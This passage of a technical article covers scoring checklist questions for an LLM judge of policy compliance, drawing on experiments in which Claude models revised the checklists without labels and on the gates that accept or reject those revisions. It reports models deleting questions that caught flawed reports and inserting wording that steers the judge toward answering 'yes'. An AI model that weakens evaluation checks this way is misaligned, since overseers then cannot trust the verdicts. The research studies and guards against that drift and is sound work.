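| Question | Catch credit | False-fail blame | Unique catches |
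|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.83 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to three, the number of non-compliant refusals caught, and the blame adds up to one, the number of compliant refusals rejected. Deleting R lets refusal 4, the compliant one, pass. A and R both catch refusal 2, so the team can delete either one without losing a catch, but not both. The team therefore has to recalculate credit and blame after every change. D has no credit because none of the four refusals was unclear, but it could still catch an unclear refusal later.

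Credit also doesn't prove that a question belongs on the checklist. R received as much credit as A, although the rule doesn't cover other sources of help. A real case comes from Asgari and colleagues' storage environment, after Claude Opus had revised the hand-written checklist. All the correct reports and the report that missed a planted problem failed the same three questions. Each question received a third of the credit for catching the flawed report, even though the correct reports got the same answers.

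The method needs only the stored answers and one pass/fail label per text. It assumes that the judge's answer to a question doesn't depend on which other questions are in the checklist. Asgari and colleagues tested this by placing the same questions in shorter and longer checklists, which changed 2.1 to 3.5% of the answers. Rerunning an identical checklist changed up to 3.2% of them, so the assumption seems reasonable for their judge.

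When a compliant text is rejected, attribution identifies the question responsible but not why it went wrong. To find out, a person should answer that question for the same text. If their answer also counts against the text, the question is stricter than the rule. If not, the judge misread the text or the question. Attribution doesn't help when a non-compliant text passes every question, so someone has to read the text to find out whether the judge made a mistake or the checklist lacks a requirement.

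In the security-report experiment, the generated checklists had 92 questions across the 12 environments and wrongly failed 34 of 36 correct reports. Opus then revised them once, after seeing 36 labelled reports from four environments and the judge's answers. The revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to over 80%, without catching fewer incorrect reports. In the eight environments without labelled examples, 75.0% of correct reports passed. The 23 questions that came from the revision were assigned credit for catches equivalent to 25.5 reports, and no blame.

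### When a model revises the checklist without labels

Asking a model to review a checklist is cheaper than labelling texts. Asgari and colleagues had Claude models revise two sets of checklists for four rounds, looking for ambiguity, gaps and questions that another judge might misread. One set was hand-written, and Opus had improved the other using labels. The second column below shows how many correct reports still passed the hand-written set. The third shows how often the label-based set caught reports that omitted a real weakness that was not part of the planted scenario.

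| Reviser | Correct reports passed | Unexpected omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checklists) | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, two runs | 5.6%, 11.1% | 25.0%, 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, fixed number of questions | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written checklists became too strict, mainly because the models added demands for advice on fixing the problems. The label-based checklists, which had included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory, became too lenient about omissions. Opus deleted this question in nearly every environment and called it vague in one note. Sonnet replaced it with a closed list. In several environments, Haiku added that the inventory contained no other weaknesses, so the judge should normally answer "yes". These edits could seem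 sensible to someone who had not seen the additional weakness.

Of the 186 questions that the models deleted, 179 had caught at least one flawed report, and 78 had caught one that every other question missed. Only two had contributed to rejecting a correct report, but this number was likely to be low because the starting checklists rejected few correct reports. The 78 unique catches are stronger evidence that the models removed useful questions.

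Revision without labels also undid the gains from labels on the two public datasets. On RAGTruth, a revision based on labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and one round without labels then lowered it to 46.4%. On SummEdits, one round without labels cut the share of consistent summaries that passed from 78.4% to 54.9%. Letting Opus only delete and merge questions was much safer, but two rounds still lowered the SummEdits figure to 70.6% because merging produced longer questions.

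General advice about writing good questions can also change what a rule requires. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to rewrite prohibitions as positive requirements, because a response that says nothing automatically passes a prohibition. The prompt exempts necessary safety criteria. Without that exemption, a model might replace "Is it free of disallowed content?" with a question about whether the reply offers safe alternatives, which the refusal rule doesn't require. In *RubricOpt* (2026), the model being trained proposes changes to its own criteria. The paper warns that the model's reading of its failures can reinforce its biases, and recommends checking each proposed change against the intended behaviour.

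### Controlling revisions

Asgari and colleagues recommend treating checklist revisions like software changes, with a gate that decides which edits to accept. They tested four gates on the ten revision runs in which the models could do more than delete or merge.

The regression gate accepts or rejects each revision as a whole. It rejects any revision that does noticeably worse on the labelled reports or stops catching an unexpected omission. In nine of ten runs, it rejected every revision. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the labelled reports but, on other reports, lowered the share of correct ones that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

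The provenance gate prevents questions that came from people or labels from being deleted or rewritten. It also blocks new questions that fail more than half of all reports in their environment. With the gate, the checklist kept catching every unexpected omission it had caught before, but some harmful new questions got through because they failed too few reports. In one run, the share of correct reports that passed fell to 83.3%.

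The Shapley gate blocks the deletion of any question that has a unique catch. It also blocks new questions with any false-fail blame, and rewrites that lose a unique catch or wrongly fail another correct report. Between 83.3% and 100% of correct reports passed, but the checklists caught only 25% to 50% of unexpected omissions. Each environment had only one report with an unexpected omission, and the researchers set aside its label when they tested the gate on it, so the open question had no unique catch to protect it. They therefore recommend keeping at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw.

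Combining the provenance and Shapley gates worked best. In the runs that started from hand-written checklists, 91.7 to 95.8% of correct reports passed. In the runs that started from label-based checklists, the checklists still caught every unexpected omission. Nine of the ten runs stayed within five points of their starting quality. In the tenth, the share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%, because the program that matched old and new questions misclassified a rewritten question as an addition.

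On RAGTruth, the combined gate kept the pass rate for faithful responses at 71.4%, compared with 48.2% after two rounds of unrestricted revision without a gate. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half of the loss, with a pass rate of 68.6% compared with 58.8% without a gate and 78.4% at the start. Some of what was learned from the labels was in clauses within questions that otherwise matched the generated draft, and freezing whole questions did not fully protect them.

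The gates mostly prevented damage rather than improving the checklists. A team could get much the same protection by refusing revisions that are not based on labels. The one clear improvement came in a RAGTruth run with a fixed number of questions, where the Shapley gate accepted only some of the rewrites. The revised checklist passed 85.7% of faithful responses, up from 71.4%, and caught 92.9% of unfaithful ones, up from 89.3%.

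*MetaRubric* (2026) screens edits to criteria without needing labels for each edit. A model compares each edited criterion with the original requirement and rejects edits that weaken it, add unsupported facts or introduce a new target. It must ignore whether the edit improves agreement on other responses. For a compliance checklist, the written rule could serve as the original requirement. However, if the reviewing model shares the reviser's assumptions, it may accept an invented requirement as part of the rule.

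The evidence for drift and gates is limited. The security environments are synthetic, and each comparison includes only 24 to 36 correct reports and 8 to 12 unexpected omissions. A fall from 97% to 6% is too large to be noise, but differences of a few points between gates mean little. The public datasets have human labels, but they test whether a text is faithful to a source, not whether it follows a policy. All the judges, question writers and revisers were Claude models, and models from other developers might drift differently or might not add the same demands.

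The gates also work from yes/no answers, so they can miss changes in the probabilities. Suppose a rewrite lowers the judge's typical probability for one question from 0.95 to 0.80. Every answer is still "yes", so the regression and Shapley gates would accept the change. If the other nine questions stay at 0.95, the product of all ten falls from 0.60 to 0.50.
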